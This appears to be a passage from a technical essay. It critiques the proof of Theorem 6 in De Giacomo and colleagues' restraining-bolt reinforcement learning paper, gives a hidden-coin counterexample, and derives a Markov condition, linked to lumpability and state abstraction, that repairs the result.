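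The 1996 paper has a restriction that matters for the rest of the chain. In a footnote to their definition, Bacchus and colleagues write that they are concerned only with rewards, since "the system dynamics are already Markovian". Their construction adds the history that the rewards need but does not make the transitions Markovian, so anyone who applies it to a new set of states has to know that the transitions there are already Markovian.

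### Lemma 4: the bolt problem as an NMRDP

A restraining bolt's formulas refer to fluents that are not in the agent's states. The joint process over $S\times L$ includes these fluents, and its transitions are assumed to be Markovian. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore build an NMRDP, $M^n_{ag}$, with states $(s,l)$ and transition function $Tr^{rb}_{ag}$.

Its rewards include the bolt's pairs $(\varphi_i,r_i)$ and must also include the agent's own reward $R_{ag}(s,a,s')$. An NMRDP of this kind gives rewards only through formulas, so the proof has a formula for each possible transition:

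$$\Diamond\bigl(s\wedge a\wedge\bigcirc(\mathit{Last}\wedge s')\bigr).$$

A partial trace satisfies the formula for $(s,a,s')$ if the agent has just taken action $a$ in state $s$ and arrived in $s'$, and the agent then receives $R_{ag}(s,a,s')$. An agent with 100 states and 4 actions would need 40,000 of these formulas. Their only purpose is to put the agent's reward in the format of Theorem 1. De Giacomo and colleagues discard them in the next step of the proof, because the environment can give $R_{ag}(s,a,s')$ directly, without an automaton.

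A policy for $M^n_{ag}$ could in general depend on every past $l$, which the agent cannot see. Lemma 4 allows only policies of the form $(Q_1\times\dots\times Q_m\times S)^*\to A$, which give the same action for any two histories with the same sequence of pairs $(q,s)$, even if the fluents differ. Under this restriction, the NMRDP and the bolt problem have the same runs, rewards and policies, so the lemma is true almost by definition.

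This restriction complicates the proof, because the theorem that an optimal policy for the product yields an optimal policy for the NMRDP applies to agents that see the NMRDP's full state. The best unrestricted policy for $M^n_{ag}$ may depend on $l$, in which case the restriction excludes it. From Lemma 4 onwards, the proof therefore has to find the best policy for an agent that sees only part of the state.

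### Lemma 5: dropping the agent's memory

De Giacomo and colleagues next apply the product construction to $M^n_{ag}$. This yields the full product $M'_{ag}$, whose states are triples $(q,s,l)$ and whose transition function is

$$Tr'_{ag}(q,s,l,a,q',s',l')=\begin{cases}Tr^{rb}_{ag}(s,l,a,s',l') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,l'),\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward for each step is the sum of the agent's own reward and the bolt's, and it depends only on $s$, $a$, $s'$ and $q'$. (The paper's definition has $Tr_{ag}$ where it evidently should have $Tr^{rb}_{ag}$, since the function takes $l$ and $l'$ as arguments.) Theorem 1 guarantees that the full product is a Markov decision process equivalent to $M^n_{ag}$. By Theorem 3, an agent that observed all of $(q,s,l)$ could learn an optimal policy, but it would need the bolt's sensors.

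Lemma 5 reduces the bolt problem to learning on the full product with policies of the form $Q_1\times\dots\times Q_m\times S\to A$, which ignore $l$ and use only the current automaton states and agent state. De Giacomo and colleagues write that one can restrict history-dependent policies to these reactive ones "without loss of generality", and they support this with Theorem 1 and Lemma 2.

Those results don't remove the need for memory. For any policy that uses the history of pairs $(q,s)$, Lemma 2 gives an equivalent policy on the full product, but that policy uses the same history. Removing the memory requires the theorem that a Markov decision process has an optimal reactive policy. On the full product, that theorem gives a policy that is reactive in the full state, $Q_1\times\dots\times Q_m\times S\times L\to A$. It doesn't cover the best policy among those that cannot see $l$. For an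 agent that cannot see $l$, the full product is a partially observable process, with $(q,s)$ as the observation and $l$ hidden.

To see how memory could matter, let $h$ be everything the agent has observed and done up to a visit to $(q,s)$, and let $b_h(l)$ be the probability of fluent configuration $l$ given $h$. If the agent follows a reactive policy $\rho$ from that point on, the reward it can expect is

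$$\sum_l b_h(l)\,v^\rho(q,s,l).$$

Two histories that end in the same pair can give different weights $b_h$, so the policy with the higher sum after one history may have the lower sum after the other.

The party robot could be in this position. Suppose that minors always arrive with an adult, adults often arrive alone, and the beer is closer than the cola. The robot sees where people are, so it can tell when a guest arrives alone. Once she sits among the others, $s$ no longer shows how she arrived, and $q$ contains only what she has received. A robot with a memory could safely bring her the beer, saving the longer trip, and bring cola to guests who came with others, whereas a reactive robot has to treat both kinds of guest alike.

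Lemma 5 holds if, for every $l$ that can occur with a given $q$ and $s$, each action leads to the next triple with the same probabilities. Any plan then has the same value for all those $l$, so it makes no difference how $b_h$ distributes its weight among them, and memory is useless. De Giacomo and colleagues claim this independence from $l$, but only later, in the proof of Theorem 6, which begins by appealing to Lemma 5.

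### Theorem 6, line by line

The reduced product $M^q_{ag}$ has states $(q,s)$. Its reward $R''_{ag}(q,s,a,q',s')$ follows the same formula as the full product's reward, and De Giacomo and colleagues define its transition function $Tr''_{ag}$ as "the marginalization of" $Tr'_{ag}$ with respect to $L$. According to Theorem 6, one can learn optimal policies for the bolt problem by learning them for $M^q_{ag}$.

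The proof takes a policy $\rho$ that chooses $a=\rho(q,s)$ and runs as follows.

1. The two reward functions agree: $R'_{ag}(q,s,l,a,q',s',l')=R''_{ag}(q,s,a,q',s')$ for all $l$ and $l'$.

2. What remains to show, and what the authors call the crux, is that the value of an optimal policy on the full product does not depend on $l$:
$$v^\rho(q,s,l_1)=v^\rho(q,s,l_2)\quad\text{for all } l_1,l_2.$$

3. The Bellman equation on the full product is
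$$v^\rho(q,s,l)=\sum_{q',s',l'}P(q',s',l'\mid q,s,l,a)\,\bigl[R'_{ag}(q,s,l,a,q',s',l')+\gamma v^\rho(q',s',l')\bigr].$$

4. By line 1, $R''_{ag}(q,s,a,q',s')$ can replace $R'_{ag}$ inside the brackets.

5. One can compute $q'$ from $q$ and $l'$ and does not need $l$. Hence
$$P(q',s',l'\mid q,s,l,a)=P(q',s',l'\mid q,s,a).$$

6. After this substitution, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation no longer contains $l$. The value therefore does not depend on $l$, and one can write $v^\rho(q,s)$ for $v^\rho(q,s,l)$ and $v^\rho(q',s')$ for $v^\rho(q',s',l')$.

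7. The bracket now contains no $l'$ either, so it moves outside the sum over $l'$:
$$v^\rho(q,s)=\sum_{q',s'}\bigl[R''_{ag}(q,s,a,q',s')+\gamma v^\rho(q',s')\bigr]\sum_{l'}P(q',s',l'\mid q,s,a).$$

8. The inner sum equals $P(q',s'\mid q,s,a)$, which leaves
$$v^\rho(q,s)=\sum_{q',s'}P(q',s'\mid q,s,a)\,\bigl[R''_{ag}(q,s,a,q',s')+\gamma v^\rho(q',s')\bigr].$$
This is the Bellman equation of the reduced product, which completes the proof.

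Lines 1, 3 and 4 follow from the definitions. Line 6 follows from line 5, because a Bellman equation with $\gamma$ below 1 has only one solution and a function that does not depend on $l$ solves it. Lines 7 and 8 then follow by algebra, so the proof depends on the inference marked "hence" in line 5. The derivation never uses the optimality of $\rho$, so if it worked for optimal policies, it would work for every policy of the form $Q_1\times\dots\times Q_m\times S\to A$.

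### The step that removes $l$

One can test line 5 by splitting the probability on its left-hand side into two factors, with the chain rule for conditional probabilities:

$$P(q',s',l'\mid q,s,l,a)=\underbrace{Tr^{rb}_{ag}(s,l,a,s',l')}_{\text{how the world moves}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\mathbf 1[\,q'=\delta(q,l')\,]}_{\text{how the automata follow}}.$$

The second factor is 1 if $q'$ is the tuple that the automata reach from $q$ on reading $l'$, and 0 otherwise. De Giacomo and colleagues are right that it does not contain the old configuration $l$, because $q$ and $l'$ determine $q'$.

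But the first factor does contain $l$. It is the joint process, which is defined as a function of $s$, $l$ and $a$ because the current fluents may influence what happens next. Although $q'$ can be computed from $q$ and $l'$, the probability of $l'$ and $s'$ may still depend on $l$. Line 5 therefore needs the further premise that, for given $q$, $s$ and $a$, the probabilities $Tr^{rb}_{ag}(s,l,a,s',l')$ are the same for every $l$ that can occur with $q$ and $s$.

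A guest's age shows how easily this fails. Suppose the robot is in front of a guest who has had nothing yet, and one fluent is true when the guest there is a minor. People change seats during the evening, so the same $q$ and $s$ can occur with a minor or an adult. If the robot waits for one step and the guest stays put, the fluent keeps its value. The probability that it is true at the next step is therefore 1 if it is true now and 0 if it is false now, but line 5 would require the same probability in both cases.

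The 2019 paper does contain an assumption that resembles part of the missing premise. De Giacomo and colleagues model the agent as a Markov decision process with transition function $Tr_{ag}$, and they state that summing the $L$ components out of the joint process gives $Tr_{ag}$. On a strict reading, this means that

$$\sum_{l'}Tr^{rb}_{ag}(s,l,a,s',l')=Tr_{ag}(s,a,s')\quad\text{for every } l,$$

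so that the fluents never influence the agent's next state. That would settle the matter for $s'$. It would leave $l'$ free to depend on $l$, and $l'$ drives the automata. A guest's age makes no difference to whether the robot's gripper lets go of the glass, but it decides whether the delivery of a beer sends the automaton to its failure state.

### What marginalising can and cannot do

It may seem that the definition of $Tr''_{ag}$ avoids the problem, since it removes $L$ from the transition function by fiat. But $Tr'_{ag}$ involves two fluent configurations, the next one and the current one, and they play different roles. Summing over the next configuration is always possible:

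$$P(q',s'\mid q,s,l,a)=\sum_{l':\,\delta(q,l')=q'}Tr^{rb}_{ag}(s,l,a,s',l').$$

This still contains the current configuration $l$, as a condition. One cannot sum over a condition and be left with a probability. One can only take an average over $l$, and an average requires weights. For an agent with history $h$, the right weights are the $b_h(l)$ from before:

$$P(q',s'\mid h,a)=\sum_l b_h(l)\,P(q',s'\mid q,s,l,a).$$

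If the probabilities on the right are the same for every $l$ that can occur, the average does not depend on the weights and is a function of $q$, $s$ and $a$ alone. Otherwise, the average can change with the history and with the policy that produced that history.

Suppose the robot is holding a beer in front of a guest. If it serves a minor, the automaton always moves to its failure state, and if it serves an adult, it never does. Early in the evening 30% of the guests are minors, but by eleven o'clock most of the minors have gone home and the figure is 5%. The robot's state doesn't include the time. A policy that serves at once reaches the failure state with probability 0.3, while a policy that waits until late and then takes the same action in the same pair $(q,s)$ reaches it with probability 0.05. A transition function for the reduced product can assign only one probability to this transition,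 but the correct value depends on the policy. A Markov decision process needs transition probabilities that are the same for all policies.

Fixing a single policy, running it for a long time, and weighting each $l$ by how often it accompanies each pair would make $Tr''_{ag}$ well defined for that policy, but the proof would still fail. In line 7, the value after the step should be an average of $v^\rho(q',s',l')$ over the configurations $l'$ that occur when the agent arrives from $(q,s)$, whereas $v^\rho(q',s')$ would be an average over all arrivals in $(q',s')$. If minors tend to sit at one end of the room, a robot that has just come from that end faces a different mix of guests from the overall one. The two averages then differ, and the equation in line 8 does not hold for the true values.

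### The version of July 2018

*Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) set out an earlier form of the construction a year before the conference paper. It presented the construction as a way for an agent to learn temporal goals, rather than as a restraint imposed by an outside authority. The agent has the "stop" action that Brafman and colleagues describe, and it receives the formulas' rewards only for complete episodes.

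The two versions also differ in the policies they allow. In the July 2018 version, the problem is to find a policy of the form $S^*\to A$, which chooses actions from the agent's own past states. The solution, however, gives the agent extra memory that holds $q$, the stage each goal has reached. The agent cannot in general work out $q$ from its own states, because $q$ depends on fluents it never sees. The learned policies therefore fall outside the class in which an optimum is sought. The 2019 class, $(Q_1\times\dots\times Q_m\times S)^*\to A$, removes this mismatch because the agent now observes $q$.

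The July 2018 version gives only a proof sketch for the last theorem in the chain, also numbered 6. The 2019 paper replaces the sketch with the explicit eight-line derivation, which is much easier to check. It also drops a claim that optimal policies are guaranteed to satisfy the goals. That claim was too strong, because a policy that maximises expected reward can still violate the formulas.

The 2019 text leaves out something else, a remark that by ignoring $L$ the agent may miss better policies. The remark is correct. The robot that knows everybody's age can give the nearby beer to adults and fetch cola for minors only, while a robot without this knowledge has to fetch cola for everyone or take a risk. But it is hard to square with line 5. Suppose that line 5 were true for every action. The optimal value on the full product would then satisfy

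$$v^*(q,s,l)=\max_a\sum_{q',s',l'}P(q',s',l'\mid q,s,a)\,\bigl[R''_{ag}(q,s,a,q',s')+\gamma v^*(q',s',l')\bigr].$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $l$, so neither the optimal value nor the best action would depend on it. An agent that saw all the fluents could therefore do no better than one that saw only $q$ and $s$.

This is more than Theorem 6 claims. The theorem compares policies without access to $l$ only with one another, so policies with access could still be better. A derivation that rules this out proves too much, and De Giacomo and colleagues had allowed for the possibility in July 2018.

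### Independence as a tacit assumption

In the abstract and again in the introduction, De Giacomo and colleagues say that their result holds "under general circumstances". They don't list the circumstances. A charitable reader can take the missing premise to be one of them: given $q$, $s$ and $a$, the next agent state and fluent configuration have the same probabilities for every $l$ that can occur. With this premise added, line 5 follows from the chain rule, memory is useless in Lemma 5, and $Tr''_{ag}$ needs no weights. The rest of the proof can stand exactly as printed. (The premise asks for more than the theorem needs, because the agent never sees $l'$ and only the probabilities of $q'$ and $s'$ have to match.)

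The premise is reasonable for some kinds of fluent. If a fluent reports what the latest action did, such as "the robot has just delivered a snack", its next value depends on the robot's state and action, and perhaps on chance, but not on its previous value. The same is true of fluents that the agent's next state determines, as is usual with reward machines. The authors may have had such fluents in mind. Age, one of the party bolt's features, differs because it persists from one step to the next and the robot cannot observe it.

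Their footnote on the joint process makes the charitable reading harder to sustain. They note that one can always enlarge $L$ to obtain such a process, and add that only the fluents in the formulas "play an active role" in the construction. This is true of the automata. But suppose that $s$ and the original fluents do not determine the probabilities of what comes next, and that adding a fluent $z$ fixes this. Then $z$ must affect those probabilities, yet the final step of the proof removes it along with the rest of $l$. Unless $q$ happens to record the value of $z$, the premise fails for the same reason that $L$ had to be enlarged. Adding enough fluents gives a joint process for almost any world, but each added fluent is one more that the agent cannot see and that may affect what happens next.

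There seems to be no published erratum or discussion of the step. In May 2026, the publisher's page for the article by De Giacomo and colleagues showed the original abstract with no correction notice. De Giacomo and colleagues repeat the phrase "under general circumstances" in the abstract of their 2020 summary, again without naming a condition. The objection to line 5 therefore has no outside support, but anyone can check it against the definition of $Tr'_{ag}$, in which $l$ appears among the arguments of the joint process. Showing that Theorem 6 is false as stated takes a concrete example in which an agent with memory earns more than any reactive one, because a faulty proof can still have a true conclusion.

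## A counterexample and the condition that repairs the theorem

In a guessing game with one hidden coin toss, an agent with memory earns nearly twice as much as any deterministic reactive agent. The game meets all the assumptions that De Giacomo and colleagues state in their 2019 paper, although it is not one of their examples. One can work out the values by hand.

### The hidden coin

The agent has two states, $\mathit{start}$ and $\mathit{play}$, and two actions, 0 and 1. The bolt has two fluents, $h$ and $g$, both initially false. Either action in $\mathit{start}$ takes the agent to $\mathit{play}$, and a fair coin sets $h$ to 0 (false) or 1 (true), after which $h$ never changes. In $\mathit{play}$, each action is a guess at $h$. The fluent $g$ is true after a right guess and false after a wrong one.

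| Agent state | Action | Next agent state | Next $h$ | Next $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathit{start}$ | 0 or 1 | $\mathit{play}$ | 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each | false |
| $\mathit{play}$ | $a$ | $\mathit{play}$ | same as before | true if $a=h$, otherwise false |

The agent has no rewards of its own. The bolt gives a reward of 1 for the formula $(\neg g)\;\mathcal U\;(g\wedge\mathit{Last})$, which is true exactly when $g$ is true for the first time, so only the first right guess gets a reward. In the party robot example, a guest wants either tea or coffee and accepts only that drink. The robot can see that it is at her table, but not which drink she wants or what it has already offered her.

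The current agent state, the fluents and the action determine the probabilities of the next agent state and fluents, so a joint process over $S\times L$ exists. The agent's features and the bolt's are disjoint. The agent moves from $\mathit{start}$ to $\mathit{play}$ and stays there, whatever the fluents are, so its own states form a Markov decision process even on the strict reading of that assumption. The fluent $h$ does not occur in the formula, but De Giacomo and colleagues explicitly allow such fluents. The joint process would not exist without $h$, because if $L$ contained only $g$, the current pair $(s,l)$ would not determine whether the next guess succeeds.

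### Four values

The formula's automaton stays in $q_0$ until $g$ is first true, then passes through $q_1$ to the sink $q_2$. Since $g$ is false after the first action, the agent always reaches $\mathit{play}$ with the automaton in $q_0$. The values below are measured from that moment, with $\gamma=0.9$.

A deterministic reactive policy assigns one action to the pair $(q_0,\mathit{play})$. If that action is a wrong guess, the pair stays the same and the agent repeats the guess forever. The agent therefore earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the policy's value is 0.5.

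A reactive policy may also choose at random. If it picks each action with probability 1/2, its value satisfies $v=0.5+0.5\times0.9\times v$, which gives $v\approx0.909$. No other mixture does better. With probability $p$ of choosing action 1, the value is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{p}{0.1+0.9p}+\frac{1-p}{1-0.9p}\right],$$

which is greatest at $p=1/2$.

An agent with memory can guess 0 first and then, if necessary, 1. It earns 1 half of the time and 0.9 otherwise, so its value is 0.95. This policy belongs to the class $(Q\times S)^*\to A$ in which De Giacomo and colleagues seek an optimum, because the agent can tell from a second consecutive $(q_0,\mathit{play})$ in the history that its first guess was wrong. No policy without access to $h$ can do better, since its first guess is right only half of the time. An agent that sees $h$ guesses right the first time and earns 1.

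| Policy in $\mathit{play}$ | Value for any $\gamma$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random guess every time | $1/(2-\gamma)$ | 0.909 | 0.9990 |
| One guess, then the other | $(1+\gamma)/2$ | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| Guess with sight of $h$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |

According to Theorem 6, the agent can find an optimal policy for the bolt problem among the policies $Q\times S\to A$. The best of these earns 0.5 here, while the optimum is 0.95, so the theorem is false as stated. A policy that randomizes its actions can earn more than 0.5, but still less than 0.95. With $\gamma=0.999$, the discount factor in the 2019 experiments, the randomized policy earns almost as much as the optimum, but the best deterministic policy of this form still fails half of the time.

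The gap widens when the hidden fact has more possible values. If the agent has ten actions, only one of which works, and $\gamma=0.9$, then repeating one fixed guess has value 0.1, guessing at random each time has value 0.526, and trying the actions in turn has value 0.651.

The game also shows what goes wrong inside the reduced product. Suppose its transition function averages over the two values of $h$ with equal weights. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/2, no matter how often the agent has guessed before, and the Bellman equation assigns 0.909 to the policy "always guess 0". The true value of that policy is 0.5. In fact, all policies have the same value in this model, so an agent that solved it exactly could settle on the policy that gets stuck. (Q-learning never builds the model, and what it learns depends on how it explores.)

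### The Markov condition on the reduced product

The published proof fails here because it assumes that the probabilities of the next step do not depend on the current fluents. With the automaton in $q_0$ and the agent in $\mathit{play}$, action 1 leads to $q_1$ with probability 1 if $h=1$ and with probability 0 if $h=0$. Ruling out such differences is enough to repair the theorem.

A fluent configuration $l$ can occur with $(q,s)$ if some sequence of actions leads from the initial situation to $(q,s,l)$ with positive probability. The Markov condition on the reduced product is that, for all $q,s,a,q',s'$ and for any two configurations $l_1$ and $l_2$ that can occur with $(q,s)$,

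$$\sum_{l':\,\delta(q,l')=q'}Tr^{rb}_{ag}(s,l_1,a,s',l')\;=\sum_{l':\,\delta(q,l')=q'}Tr^{rb}_{ag}(s,l_2,a,s',l').$$

Each side is the probability that action $a$ takes the agent to the pair $(q',s')$. When the two sides are always equal, their common value $P(q',s'\mid q,s,a)$ is a well-defined transition function for the reduced product and involves no weights over $l$.

The condition is weaker than the premise missing from the published proof because it lets the individual probabilities of $l'$ depend on $l$. Suppose one fluent records whether a guest is wearing a hat. It keeps its value from step to step, so $l'$ depends on $l$. But if hats affect neither the formula nor anything the robot can observe, the sums are the same for guests with and without hats.

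The restriction to configurations that can occur also matters. In the coin game, $q_1$ occurs only when $g$ is true, so the condition does not have to cover $q_1$ with $g$ false. The game has four pairs to check. Only one configuration can occur with $(q_0,\mathit{start})$, and both $(q_1,\mathit{play})$ and $(q_2,\mathit{play})$ lead to $(q_2,\mathit{play})$ with certainty. The condition fails only at $(q_0,\mathit{play})$, but this single failure makes a deterministic reactive agent lose almost half of the optimal value.

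### Proof of the repaired theorem

Assume that the sets of states, actions and fluents are finite, that $\gamma<1$, that the Markov condition holds, and that the reward for a step is a function $R''(q,s,a,q',s')$ of what the agent can see. Then some deterministic policy $Q\times S\to A$ is as good as any other policy, even one that depends on the current and past values of every fluent.

The proof considers an agent that sees the whole triple $(q,s,l)$ and has $n$ steps left. Let $V_n(q,s,l)$ be the most it can expect to earn. The claim is that $V_n(q,s,l)$ is the same for all $l$ that can occur with $(q,s)$.

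For $n=0$ the claim is true, because $V_0=0$ everywhere. Now suppose that it is true for $n$, and write $V_n(q',s')$ for the common value. With $n+1$ steps left, the agent can expect

$$V_{n+1}(q,s,l)=\max_a\sum_{q',s'}\;\sum_{l':\,\delta(q,l')=q'}Tr^{rb}_{ag}(s,l,a,s',l')\,\bigl[R''(q,s,a,q',s')+\gamma V_n(q',s')\bigr].$$

If $l$ can occur with $(q,s)$, then every $l'$ with a positive probability in this sum can occur with $(q',s')$, so the induction hypothesis applies to it. The bracket does not contain $l'$ and can move outside the inner sum. By the Markov condition, what remains of the inner sum is $P(q',s'\mid q,s,a)$. Hence

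$$V_{n+1}(q,s,l)=\max_a\sum_{q',s'}P(q',s'\mid q,s,a)\,\bigl[R''(q,s,a,q',s')+\gamma V_n(q',s')\bigr].$$

The right-hand side does not contain $l$, so the claim is also true for $n+1$.

To extend this to an endless run, let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward for a single step. The rewards after step $n$ contribute at most $\gamma^nR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which tends to 0, so the optimal value of the full product is the limit of $V_n$ and does not depend on $l$ either. In the limit, the last equation becomes the Bellman equation for optimal values on the reduced product. An action that attains the maximum for $(q,s)$ is optimal for every $l$ that can occur with that pair. Choosing such an action for each pair gives a reactive policy as good as the best policy that sees all the fluents. A policy that remembers earlier pairs cannot do better, since an agent that sees all the fluents could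 follow it too.

The agent can also learn the optimal policy by Q-learning if it explores enough and its step sizes shrink at the right rate. After any history, the probability of the next pair is an average, over the possible $l$, of sums that all equal $P(q',s'\mid q,s,a)$. The transition probabilities from $(q,s)$ are therefore the same on every visit, which is what the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires of the dynamics.

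Without some condition of this kind, the bolt problem is a general partially observable decision problem, which is much harder to solve. Cipollone's doctoral thesis, *Markov Representations* (2024), reviews the known complexity results. Computing an optimal policy for a known Markov decision process takes polynomial time. Computing one for a known partially observable process is PSPACE-hard in the length of the horizon, and undecidable if the horizon is infinite.

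### Three ways to meet the condition

Some fluents depend only on what the agent can see, as in reward machines. If $l'=\lambda(s,a,s')$ for some function $\lambda$, and the agent's own states are Markov on the strict reading, then the sum in the Markov condition does not depend on $l$. It equals $Tr_{ag}(s,a,s')$ when $q'=\delta(q,\lambda(s,a,s'))$ and 0 otherwise. The agent need not know $\lambda$ or be able to evaluate the fluents.

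Chance can also set the fluents anew at every step. If the probability of $l'$ is a function $D(l'\mid s,a,s')$ that does not involve the old configuration, the sum becomes

$$Tr_{ag}(s,a,s')\sum_{l':\,\delta(q,l')=q'}D(l'\mid s,a,s').$$

For example, suppose each tray the robot carries past the tables has a 20% chance of annoying somebody, regardless of what happened earlier, and the bolt's formula forbids annoying anyone. The robot never observes the annoyance, but past annoyance does not help predict future annoyance. It affects only whether the formula is satisfied, and the automaton keeps track of that.

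A hidden fact may also persist and affect the future, provided that $q$ records it. Suppose a fluent $d$ becomes true when a guest has a drink and stays true afterward. The robot cannot see $d$, and $d$ determines whether another drink would break the rule. The automaton must track $d$ to apply the rule, so $d$ has only one possible value in each automaton state except the failure state. Both values may be possible in the failure state, but the automaton never leaves that state. As long as $d$ does not affect the robot's own movements, it has no further influence on the next pair $(q',s')$.

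The designer can therefore repair the coin game by adding the pair $(\Diamond h,0)$ to the bolt. The new formula carries a reward of 0, which the definition of a bolt allows, but its automaton moves to an accepting state if $h$ becomes 1 and stays in its start state otherwise. Because $h$ is fixed after the first action, the agent can now use the extended $q$ to determine whether to guess 0 or 1. The Markov condition holds, and a deterministic reactive policy earns 1. However, the designer must know that $h$ matters, and the bolt must be able to sense $h$.

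### Markov agent states are neither enough nor necessary

In the coin game, the agent's own states form a Markov decision process, but the reduced product does not satisfy the Markov condition because $h$ affects the automaton.

Conversely, the Markov condition can hold when the agent's own states are not Markov. Suppose the robot sees only whether a table is occupied or empty, and the guest leaves one step after she gets a drink. The fluent $d$ is true once she has had the drink, and the bolt's formula is $\Diamond d$. If the robot waits at an occupied table, the table will be empty at the next step if $d$ is true and still occupied if it is false, so the robot's state alone does not determine what happens next. But the automaton for $\Diamond d$ is in its accepting state exactly when $d$ is true, so $q$ and $s$ together determine it.

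Summing the Markov condition over all $q'$ shows that the probability of $s'$ must not vary with $l$ once $q$ and $s$ are fixed. It may still vary with $q$, so the repaired theorem does not need a separate process $Tr_{ag}$ over the agent's states. If the agent's own states are Markov, it remains to check whether the fluents affect the probability of $q'$ for a given $s$, $a$ and $s'$.

### What the agent's reward may depend on

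The proof allows any reward that is a function of $q$, $s$, $a$, $q'$ and $s'$. The bolt's rewards and the agent's own reward $R_{ag}(s,a,s')$ both have this form, and $R_{ag}$ could also depend on $q$. The proof does not cover a reward that depends on $l$.

Suppose that a robot reaches a room through a left or a right corridor, with probability 1/2 each. It can see which corridor it is in, but once it enters the room, only a hidden fluent records which corridor it took. The room has two buttons, and pressing either one ends the task. The robot's own reward is 1 if it presses the button on the side it came from. The bolt's automaton has a single state, so it plays no part.

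The transitions satisfy the Markov condition because both corridors lead to the room and both buttons lead to the end. But a deterministic reactive policy always presses the same button in the room and earns 0.5 on average, while a robot that remembers the corridor earns 1. The Markov condition alone is therefore not enough for the theorem to hold.

Cipollone separates the two requirements for the same reason. Given the latest observation and action, earlier events must not affect the probability of the next observation or the probability of the next reward. Some systems meet only one requirement. For example, the room with two buttons meets the one about observations but not the one about rewards.

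The proof also works under the weaker assumption that the expected reward for each $(q,s,a)$ is the same for all $l$ that can occur with $(q,s)$. For instance, a guest may tip at random if the average tip does not depend on anything hidden. The assumption fails if adults tip more than minors and the robot cannot tell them apart.

### Lumpability

The Markov condition is closely related to lumpability, a property of some Markov chains, which are Markov processes without actions. If we group a chain's states into blocks and record only which block it is in, the recorded sequence need not be a Markov chain. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved that it is one for every starting distribution exactly when, for any two blocks $E$ and $F$, each state in $E$ has the same total probability of moving into $F$. They called such a chain lumpable.

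For the bolt, the states are the triples $(q,s,l)$, and each block contains all triples with the same $q$ and $s$. The Markov condition is Kemeny and Snell's criterion applied separately to each action and only to triples that can occur.

Kemeny and Snell's criterion is exact if the recorded sequence has to be Markov for every starting distribution, but the bolt problem has one given start. They also studied weak lumpability, where the recorded sequence is Markov for some starting distributions but perhaps not for others. Peng (1996) restates their criterion for this case, comparing probability distributions over a block instead of single states within it.

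The corresponding condition for the bolt uses the weights $b_h(l)$, the probabilities of the fluent configurations given everything the agent has observed and done. (The subscript $h$ here is a history, not the coin.) For every action $a$ and next pair $(q',s')$, the average

$$\sum_l b_h(l)\sum_{l':\,\delta(q,l')=q'}Tr^{rb}_{ag}(s,l,a,s',l')$$

must be the same for all histories that end in $(q,s)$, whichever policy produced them. The agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose state it can see, so some reactive policy is at least as good as any other policy without access to $l$. This is all that Theorem 6 claims.

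A small change to the coin game shows that this condition can hold when the stronger one fails. Suppose a new coin toss replaces $h$ after every guess. The next guess must match that toss, so $h$ still determines whether it succeeds, and the Markov condition fails. But an agent that cannot see $h$ always has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. All policies that cannot see $h$ therefore have value 0.909, and memory does not help. An agent that sees $h$ still earns 1.

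Now suppose the coin is tossed after the agent guesses, and the guess must match this new toss. The Markov condition holds, and even an agent that sees the previous toss earns only 0.909. An agent without the bolt's sensors cannot tell this game from the previous one.

The averaged condition is also easier to test, because it concerns only probabilities that can be estimated from the agent's own record. In the original coin game, a first guess succeeds half of the time, but repeating a failed guess never works. A log of automaton states, agent states and actions is enough to find this pattern. Testing the stronger condition also requires a record of the fluents.

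### Five kinds of state abstraction

In reinforcement learning, merging states is called state abstraction. An abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps the states of a decision process to a smaller set, on which the agent plans or learns. Leaving the fluents out of the full product is the abstraction $\phi(q,s,l)=(q,s)$.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five kinds of abstraction by what the merged states have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the main results. In the bolt setting, these results concern what must be the same for every $l$ that can occur with $(q,s)$.

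| The same for every such $l$ | Is an optimal policy of the merged process optimal in the full one? | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of the next merged state | yes | converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | yes | converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | yes | converges to an optimal policy |
| An optimal action and its value | yes | greedy policy is optimal, but the values may not converge if behaviour keeps changing |
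| An optimal action only | not always | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

Together, the Markov condition and the reward assumption put the bolt in the first row. Walsh and colleagues give bisimulation as an example of this type of abstraction, and *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) describes bisimulations as the abstractions that preserve the Markov property. But usage varies. According to *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds*, model irrelevance, another name for the first row, implies bisimulation but not the reverse. The equation for the Markov condition avoids this ambiguity.

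Hanna notes in lecture slides on state abstraction that a merged process needs weights over the original states for its rewards and transitions to be Markov. The choice of weights makes no difference in the first row.

The rows below the first show why the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the robot greets a guest, who then tells the bolt whether she wants tea or coffee. Her answer determines which of two states the automaton moves to, and the bolt gives a reward of 1 if the robot brings the right drink at the next step. Before the greeting, the guest's taste is a hidden fluent that determines the next automaton state, so the Markov condition fails. But the robot sees the new automaton state in time to bring the right drink, so greeting her has value 0.9 whichever drink she wants. The optimal action values therefore do not depend on the hidden fluent, and a reactive policy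 is optimal.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) studies such cases for histories as well as states. The thesis calls a process Q-uniform if all histories that map to the same merged state have the same action values, and proves that Q-learning converges in such processes even if the merged process is not Markov.

Learning can still fail when the same action is optimal for every $l$. Suppose the robot chooses between two rooms. A guest in the left room always accepts a cola, and a guest in the right room accepts one with probability 0.5. The robot has only one attempt and earns a reward of 1 if the guest accepts a cola. Guests accept no other drink. Going left carries a penalty of 0.1. Once the robot is at a table, neither $q$ nor $s$ shows which room it is in, but offering a cola is the best action in both.

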